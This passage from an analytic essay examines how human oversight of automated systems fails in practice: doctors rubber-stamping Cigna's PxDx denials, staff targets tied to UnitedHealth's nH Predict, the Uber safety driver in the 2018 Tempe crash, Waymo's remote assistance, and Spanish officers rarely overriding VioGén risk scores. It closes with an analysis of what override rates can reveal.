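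This is strong evidence that the oversight was nominal, but it does not show how many of the denials were wrong, because ProPublica's figures do not include an error rate. Even if the list were right 95% of the time, doctors who signed everything would have approved 15,000 wrong denials in two months.

Time records are best used to find reviews that were too short to be real, because a long review time proves much less than a short one. The participants in the heart-sound experiment listened to every recording and still accepted many of the AI's errors. If a regulator set a minimum review time, a doctor could also meet it by leaving the file open without reading it. A regulator should ask for the time on each case, since an average can hide a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones.

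### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that its reviews never deny anyone care because they come after treatment. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that the company has also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, was unconvinced that PxDx speeds up payment, since the company had been paying these claims before.

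Cigna gave a fuller answer in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a California lawsuit. It said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and that they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical literature.

If experts have settled when a test is useful, applying their rule to a claim may take little judgement. In that case, though, the second doctor's signature adds almost nothing unless that doctor can see facts about the patient that the rule does not cover. Cigna's list of what its doctors looked at does not include the patient's medical record. The company also says that its medical directors "can and would" reverse denials on appeal when someone shows them that the test was necessary, which suggests that they had the skill but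 lacked the information.

Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits in March 2025. According to Cigna, the judge found nothing in the plaintiffs' health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge let two other claims proceed, one that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and one for unfair competition under California law.

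A named plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs request class-action status on 29 October and that Cigna file its opposition in January 2027. The two sides are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. As of those filings, the California court had not decided whether the PxDx reviews were lawful.

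### Freedom to depart from nH Predict

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns staff who did know something about their patients. The software compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the company that makes the software, in 2020. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows each patient and may approve more days, but only a physician may deny them.

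In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the software's estimate in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, a coordinator with 27 patients, each with an estimated stay of 17 days, would be allowed fewer than five extra days in total. If one patient needed two more weeks of intravenous antibiotics, that would take about three times the allowance, and the coordinator would miss the target unless other patients went home early.

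Former coordinators said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing its performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. When coordinators did request more time, their requests were not always fully reviewed. In 2021, staff complained that physicians had ended coverage for patients still on intravenous drugs. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

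UnitedHealth Group responds in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that physicians make every denial by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, and do not rely on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's return home and to help schedule reviews, but they decide the schedule using their clinical judgement. UnitedHealth told STAT that it does not reward staff for using the tool to deny care, and a naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to the care of individual patients.

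At least one older record conflicts with this account. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned the company, a naviHealth medical director cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days when arguing that an 85-year-old woman no longer qualified for care. A federal judge later called her insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

The target could matter even if physicians never looked at the estimate. A coordinator could approve more days without asking a physician, but was accountable for each added day.

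The US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the original claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. It has not ruled on the remaining question, which is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and that company's software, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone.

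### What California's SB 1120 can fix

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues must make that decision. *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, interprets the law as covering reviews both before and after treatment, so it would apply to a system like PxDx.

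California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) lists the competence requirement as existing law. The plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on the same section of the state's health code that SB 1120 amended. If they are right that this section applied to PxDx, California already had a rule about who could sign a denial when Cigna's doctors were signing thousands a day.

A rule about qualifications could not have fixed what went wrong there. The California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code section 1370.2*, a neighbouring provision on contested claims, defines a competent reviewer as one with relevant education, training and expertise. A cardiologist who signs 50 denials of heart tests in ten seconds meets that definition as fully as one who reads every chart.

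SB 1120 does more to ensure that doctors have the information they need. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it requires decisions to be based on the patient's medical history and individual clinical circumstances. An insurer would struggle to defend a denial that a doctor signed after seeing only a procedure and a diagnosis code. The requirement also offers some protection against rushed reviews, because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time per case, so a doctor who skims the chart for 20 seconds might technically comply.

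The law does not ban quotas either. An insurer could give specialists the full record and still rank them each month by how many cases they clear, or discipline a coordinator whose patients stay too long. A report quoted by the journalist Sheyner warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even when insurers use it only to approve care.

The federal rule for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, has a similar gap. Since 2024, it has required insurers to decide medical necessity from each patient's circumstances and barred them from using an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. It does not address the targets set for the staff who can prevent a denial. A federal judge applied the same principle of individual assessment in 1987, holding in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing-home patients were entitled to it when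 their need for physical therapy was decided.

Some states regulate how a reviewer works as well as who the reviewer is. Maryland's law on employer health plans requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible, and the state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped software's decisions would find it difficult to comply. Connecticut requires a "reasonable investigation based on all available information", according to Healthcare Dive's report on the lawsuit there. These standards address the failure at Cigna more directly than rules about who the reviewer is, but a court or regulator must still decide how much investigation is reasonable.

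All of these rules are hard to enforce from outside the insurer. A denial letter shows a doctor's name but not how long the doctor spent on the case, which files they opened or how the insurer evaluates them. The figures on PxDx and the 1% target became public because journalists obtained internal documents. In November 2023 the federal Medicare agency told STAT that it was looking into the allegations about naviHealth and might take enforcement action. Fenwick notes that SB 1120 includes audit and compliance-review requirements. These could help if California's regulators asked for time records and staff targets as well as coverage policies.

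If regulators ensured that doctors properly reviewed every denial, insurers would probably first respond by denying fewer cheap tests. When a careful review costs more than the claim, an insurer saves money by paying, as Cigna did before PxDx. Patients like van Terheyden would benefit, but insurers would also pay for more tests that patients did not need and pass some of that cost on through higher premiums. A fall in denials would therefore be weak evidence that doctors were reviewing the remaining ones more carefully.

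## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 fatal crash

Someone who oversees a self-driving car has only seconds to correct its mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber, which had developed the driving system, employed her to oversee it by watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

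The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not assign legal blame. Its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows in unusual detail what the safety driver could have done and what Uber had left her to do.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph. Its sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

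| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected an object, and the software classified it as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that the object would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | It reclassified the object as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It switched back to "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
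| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The software failed to predict Herzberg's path for two reasons. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as something new with no known direction. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for this. Uber therefore knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it.

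An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash. The NTSB acknowledges that even a careful driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. Full braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds. The agency estimates that an attentive operator had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The street lighting was also good enough to see her. In a reconstruction four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although the driver was going only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

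### What Uber left to one person

Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation probably overstated the system's performance, since the manufacturer ran it and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing firm, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

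Uber's own software could brake, but the company worried that false alarms would make it brake hard unnecessarily. So when the software detected an emergency, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over, without warning the operator. If the emergency continued, the software braked hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

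This made the operator responsible for the most urgent emergencies but did not alert her when one began. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. With a similar reaction time, she would have been too late even if an alarm had sounded as soon as the software recognised the emergency, so the operator could prevent such a crash only if she was already watching.

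Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez started her training as the second person and switched to working alone that October. The change removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road. It also weakened supervision, because Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its rules, and there was no longer a colleague in the car to see a violation.

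Vasquez's training was not the problem. The programme lasted at least three weeks and included emergency handling on a closed course, the system's limitations and a driving test. She had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue and drug impairment as causes.

Uber did much less to check whether its trained operators were paying attention. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. With so few checks, it probably missed others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. At the end of 2017 she had received an award for professionalism, collaboration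 and initiative.

The video from Vasquez's last trip would have worried any supervisor who saw it, because she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. If two people had each looked away that often, and independently, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. The benefit of a second operator could be larger than this suggests, since few people would stream a television show beside a colleague whose job was to record what happened.

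### Attention when nothing goes wrong

The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face for two hours and respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about one double jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that, although the task got no harder.

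A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which the NTSB cites, is closer to the safety driver's job. Volunteers did flight-simulator tasks by hand while an automated system managed the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. But people whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures.

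People can monitor automation well, at least for a short time, if nothing competes for their attention. Uber's operators had to record events as well as watch the road, and they worked shifts of several hours. Their system also failed rarely enough to seem trustworthy. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode across all its test sites. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, so operators had little experience of the software causing a collision.

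These findings do not fully excuse Vasquez. Mackworth's volunteers tried to concentrate and could not keep it up, whereas phone records show that an account belonging to Vasquez streamed a television show throughout the trip. Still, boredom makes a phone more tempting, and an employer can expect some of its 254 operators in Tempe to give in.

After the crash, Uber changed the safety driver's job. It put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. All of this was possible before the crash, although keeping the braking on required engineering work to stop the radars from interfering with each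 other.

### One prosecution

Because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber, it asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019).

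Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her personal phone. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The phone in the console was outside the camera's view, and the streaming records do not show where she was looking. If her lawyers were right, Uber's messages had helped to distract her. But Vasquez had originally told investigators that she was using the tablet,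 and its records show that she was not.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who later studied Duke's sepsis nurses, used the crash to illustrate the "moral crumple zone". In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*). The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The idea concerns public perceptions of responsibility, unlike the "liability sink".

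At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Headlines blamed human error, but the operators made the wrong decision largely because they had bad information. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter.

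Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand.

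Elish argues that certification rules make this kind of blame more likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. When the autopilot has met that specification, the pilot seems to be the only part that failed. US aviation rules also make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

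Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and within days the police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault.

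One objection is that Vasquez had a clear duty and broke it. The prosecutor told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. Unlike the crew of Flight 447, she did not face a confusing emergency. She could see the road, she knew how to brake, and her employer had told her not to use a phone. If she had been watching, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

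This reply makes a convincing case for holding Vasquez responsible, but not for holding only her responsible. She had no say over the disabled braking, the one-second delay without a warning, or the decision to make her work alone. Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber removed the second employee. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

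Under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, Vasquez should answer for using her phone and Uber for the design of the job. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's phone use. There may be good legal reasons for that, since a crime is hard to prove when many people each made part of a bad decision, but Polk's letter does not say whether this was the obstacle to charging Uber.

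### Feeling responsible without a choice

Vasquez could have braked at any time. Some overseers have less choice, and an experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests they also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos of drone flights. In each, the drone got into trouble and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from.

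On the first nine flights, the AI always left the right action available, so people with only one option made the best decisions and made them fastest. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people with one option felt less responsible than the other groups, and felt they had known less and had less effect on the outcome. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

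The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. They also rated how responsible they felt, which may not match how responsible they were. This difference matters for the people with two options, who felt about as responsible as those with six but whose decisions were no more accurate. A company could therefore keep its overseers feeling responsible by adding a second button of little use. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Participants in all groups could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it would not have saved the drone.

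### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle responsibility before an accident happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The user must still be fit to drive and deal with matters such as insurance.

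The car may prompt the user to take over, but it must give a noticeable warning and enough time to respond, and it must cope safely if the user does nothing. The user's immunity ends when they take control or the time to respond runs out. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact would fall far short of this standard.

However, the Act would not have protected Vasquez. Uber's car needed someone to watch the road constantly, so it would not have counted as self-driving, and she would have remained its driver. The Act makes companies responsible for finished products, but safety drivers are most common during testing. It also creates offences for companies that withhold safety information or falsify it, with heavier penalties when someone dies or is seriously injured, but these would not obviously cover a decision to use one operator instead of two.

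For testing, a rule about the operator's working conditions would probably do more. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and explain how they would manage inattentive operators. Arizona had no such process when Herzberg died, and still had none when the NTSB published its report in November 2019. The British government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring its Automated Vehicles Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the Act works.

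### Remote assistance in 2026

Many robotaxis now have nobody in the driver's seat, but people still help them remotely. Waymo, the largest US operator, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not monitor the cars continuously. In an ambiguous situation, a car's software sends an agent a question and can accept or reject the answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph.

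*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward Markey's office, states that none of the seven companies it covers would tell him how often their cars need help. At Waymo, seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which is less than 1.8 minutes for each of the company's more than 400,000 weekly rides, even if agents are never idle. A typical ride must therefore need little help, although a few could need a lot.

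Remote assistance largely avoids the problem of sustained attention, because the agent answers a question instead of watching an empty road. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's software did not detect the danger in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late for an agent to help. No human oversees a robotaxi for errors it does not detect, so its safety then depends on the software and the company's testing.

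Companies also set their own standards for these agents. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines. Waymo checks agents' driving records and criminal backgrounds, tests them for drugs and requires a driver's licence, but those abroad need only a local one. Markey's report criticises this because traffic rules differ between countries. It also criticises the longer communication delay with agents abroad, typically 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the US.

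The lack of local knowledge seems a more serious concern than the delay. At 45 mph, the extra tenth of a second each way adds about 13 feet of travel to an exchange, which is small compared with the distance the car covers while a person reads and answers a question. If the car has already stopped, the delay adds no travel. The delay would matter much more if agents steered the cars, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

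The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave it incorrect information, although the companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report does not establish whether the agent had a US licence. It shows that Waymo's software could not be relied on to catch the agent's mistake, a weakness Vasquez shared when she was supervising Uber's software. Markey's office has announced plans for a bill on agents' location, qualifications and communication delays, with reporting requirements for companies.

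*Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) describes a September 2026 proposal motivated partly by safety but more by a wish to protect drivers' jobs. The requirement might well protect jobs, but the person behind the wheel would be watching a car that seldom needs them, which is the task people find hardest to keep doing. To make that person an effective overseer, Waymo would also need to monitor their attention, limit their hours and keep the car's own emergency braking on.

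## Officials who may overrule a risk score

Officials who work with risk scores usually have hours or days to correct a machine, whereas Vasquez had seconds. They are often allowed to replace the score with their own judgement, but they seldom do. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again, and officers have reportedly kept its score about 95% of the time.

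The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. It adds up weighted answers to a form and does not learn as it runs. It is therefore simpler than most of the AI systems described so far, although *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) considers it likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. As an overseer, the officer still has to notice when the score does not fit the woman in front of them.

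### From interview to score

The current version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The police gather information from the woman, the man, witnesses, relatives and documents. They do this even if the woman has not filed a complaint.
2. An officer, never the victim, fills in a form about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known".
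3. The software assigns a risk level.
4. The officer may raise the level if signs that the form does not cover make this necessary to protect the woman.
5. The officer must finish a first assessment before the woman leaves the station, but has up to 72 hours to redo it with better information.

Each level requires protection measures and sets a deadline for the next assessment. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, gives the ministry's figures for October 2026.

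| Risk level | Active cases | Share | Reassessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | 83.7% | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
| Medium | 16,405 | 15.3% | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | 1.0% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

The previous version had a fifth level, "not appreciated", for women at no more risk than the general population. The ministry dropped it partly because some of those women later suffered serious attacks. This made the labels more accurate, but nearly as many women remained at the bottom of the scale. In 2021 the two lowest levels held 87% of active cases, according to Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a foundation that examines algorithms.

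Eticas also found that the designers of an earlier version had set the cut-off points partly so that the number of women at each level would match the resources for protecting them. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of the audit, concludes from this that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as funding allows. This overstates the finding, because the cut-offs do not change when a budget shrinks. Still, an officer who thinks a "low" score is wrong may be disagreeing with a decision about resources as much as with an estimate of danger.

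### An override that only goes up

The ministry's protocol leaves the final assessment to the officer, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but officers can only raise a score. This limit is sensible because a wrongly lowered score could lead to a death, while a wrongly raised one mostly wastes police time. However, officers also fill in the form, so they can lower a score without recording an override by marking an indicator "no" instead of "yes".

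Eticas took the 95% figure from a 2014 publication. Officials gave journalists about the same figure for The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour had barely changed or people were repeating an old number. Both sources predate VioGén-2, so neither shows how often officers raise its scores.

Raising a score also creates work. A low-risk case without court measures needs one reassessment in 90 days, whereas a high-risk case needs about 13, plus the extra protection. If an officer cannot provide all the measures, the protocol requires them to tell whoever can assign more staff and to record the problem in the system. On paper, then, a staff shortage should not keep a score down. But some officers work with more than 100 victims each, according to a police union quoted by The New York Times, and a representative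 of another union said too few officers had the training to keep up.

The 2025 instruction requires the ministry and police forces to include the new procedure in their training programmes, and officers have a guide to interpreting each indicator. But the training clause sets no minimum hours and no test of whether an officer can recognise a score that is too low. The data protection clause is stricter and requires compulsory attendance, proof that staff have passed and periodic renewal. An officer could therefore have well-documented training in handling a victim's data but much less training in judging her risk.

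### The killings that followed low scores

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home near Madrid. After an officer worked through 35 yes-or-no questions, VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the score, and seven weeks later her husband killed her.

The officer had the authority to raise the score but apparently had little information. Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams told The New York Times that the police had not interviewed them, and staff at her children's school had also seen signs of trouble. The 72 hours allowed for improving an assessment might help in such a case, if someone has time to interview the neighbours.

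A low score can also influence people who did not produce it. In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Judges are supposed to be a second check on the system, but they can't be if they rely on its score. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that such tools weaken officials' capacity to decide and judges' independence, and calls for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions.

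The New York Times found the VioGén risk scores of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them had been rated negligible or low. The ministry objected that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also noted that only about 0.03% of the women in the system had been killed, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of that fall VioGén caused.

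The score does carry information about risk, although 55 of the 98 deaths (56%) were in cases scored negligible or low. Those cases made up about 83% of active cases in 2024, and the other 17% accounted for 44% of the deaths. Very roughly, a woman rated medium or higher was almost four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower, even though she should have had more protection.

The regional government of Madrid has made a weaker version of the argument. In March 2026 it demanded a review because three of the last four women killed in the region had low scores (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Since more than four-fifths of cases are rated low, three out of four is about what chance would produce, and four deaths are too few to judge anything from. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that in October the government asked for an urgent review of the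 algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme. We cannot tell from that percentage alone whether the scores are too low.

Killings are also so rare that neither software nor an officer can predict them well. About one woman in 3,300 (0.03%) was killed. Even if an officer could pick out women at ten times that risk, about 329 in 330 of them would survive. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) explains that the main score, in the version it analysed, measured the risk of any repeat violence, however mild, not specifically the risk of a killing. A separate scale, added in 2019, flags potentially lethal cases, and VioGén then recommends that the court order further assessments. In October 2026 there were 14,037 such cases. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the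 units that assess victims are overloaded or do not exist yet, although the specialist prosecutor she interviewed called VioGén-2 a "good" tool.

Better scores would not help most victims. Partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain between the start of 2026 and 23 November. AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026) reports no record of an earlier complaint in 34 of those cases, so most of these women probably never had a score for an officer to raise. Eight of the other 13 had a restraining order in force, which the killer broke.

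*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry is now preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from an analysis of dozens of killings and attempted killings. The next government will have to introduce it. The ministry can identify possible factors from these cases, but to weight the factors properly it also needs to know how common they are among women who were not attacked again.

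### Poland's one override in 170

Poland had an even lower override rate. From 2014, its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk entered a person's answers to 24 questions about their circumstances and readiness to work, and could change the profile the software assigned. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, obtained official figures showing that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

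Clerks had little time for each profile, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the software was objective. More training might have corrected that belief, but not the lack of time or the fear. The clerks had the same formal authority as a colleague who felt free to disagree.

Other institutions stopped the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the profiling, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a statute, not just a ministerial regulation, to collect the data. The government abolished the system in 2019.

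### What an override rate can prove

An official's override rate alone does not show how carefully they review risk scores. Officials who rarely overrule scores may be reviewing accurate ones, or they may be accepting them without looking. Frequent overrides may come from catching errors or from needlessly changing sound scores.

Suppose VioGén rates 1,000 women as low risk, and 140 of them will be attacked again unless the police do more. That share matches ministry figures from 2024, in which 14% of women rated low risk reported further harm. Suppose also that officers raise 50 of the 1,000 scores, an override rate of 5%.

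| How well officers choose | Raised, would have been attacked | Raised, would not have been | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 7 | 43 | 5% | 5% |
| Fairly well | 20 | 30 | 14% | 3.5% |
| Very well | 40 | 10 | 29% | 1.2% |

(A woman with a one-in-seven risk may deserve a "low" score even if she is later attacked, so "detection" here means reaching her, not proving the software wrong.)

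The override rate limits the share of errors that officials can catch. Officers who raise 50 scores can reach at most 50 of the 140 women, or 36%. In general, if officials override a share r of cases and the system is wrong in a share e, they can catch at most r/e of the errors. If even 5% of Poland's profiles were wrong, clerks who overrode 0.58% of them caught at most 12% of the errors. But this calculation requires an estimate of the error rate, which cannot be derived from the number of overrides.

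To find out whether overrides help, a deployer has to track outcomes both where officials changed the score and where they accepted it. If officers choose well, women whose scores they raised should face more danger than women whose equally low scores they left alone. The extra protection that comes with a raised score makes this hard to measure, because if it prevents attacks, the officer's decision looks like a false alarm.

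The officer could record a risk level before seeing the software's. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, recommended this order to The New York Times, and it would also show how often officers disagree with the score but let it stand. The ministry could then compare later attacks among women with the same final risk level and protection but different initial judgements from officers. It could also have specialists reassess a random sample of accepted scores without seeing the originals. Eticas recommends that officers attach a written justification to each score. This would help an auditor tell whether an officer had considered the score or just clicked to accept it, although officers with 100 cases might soon paste the same sentence into many of them.

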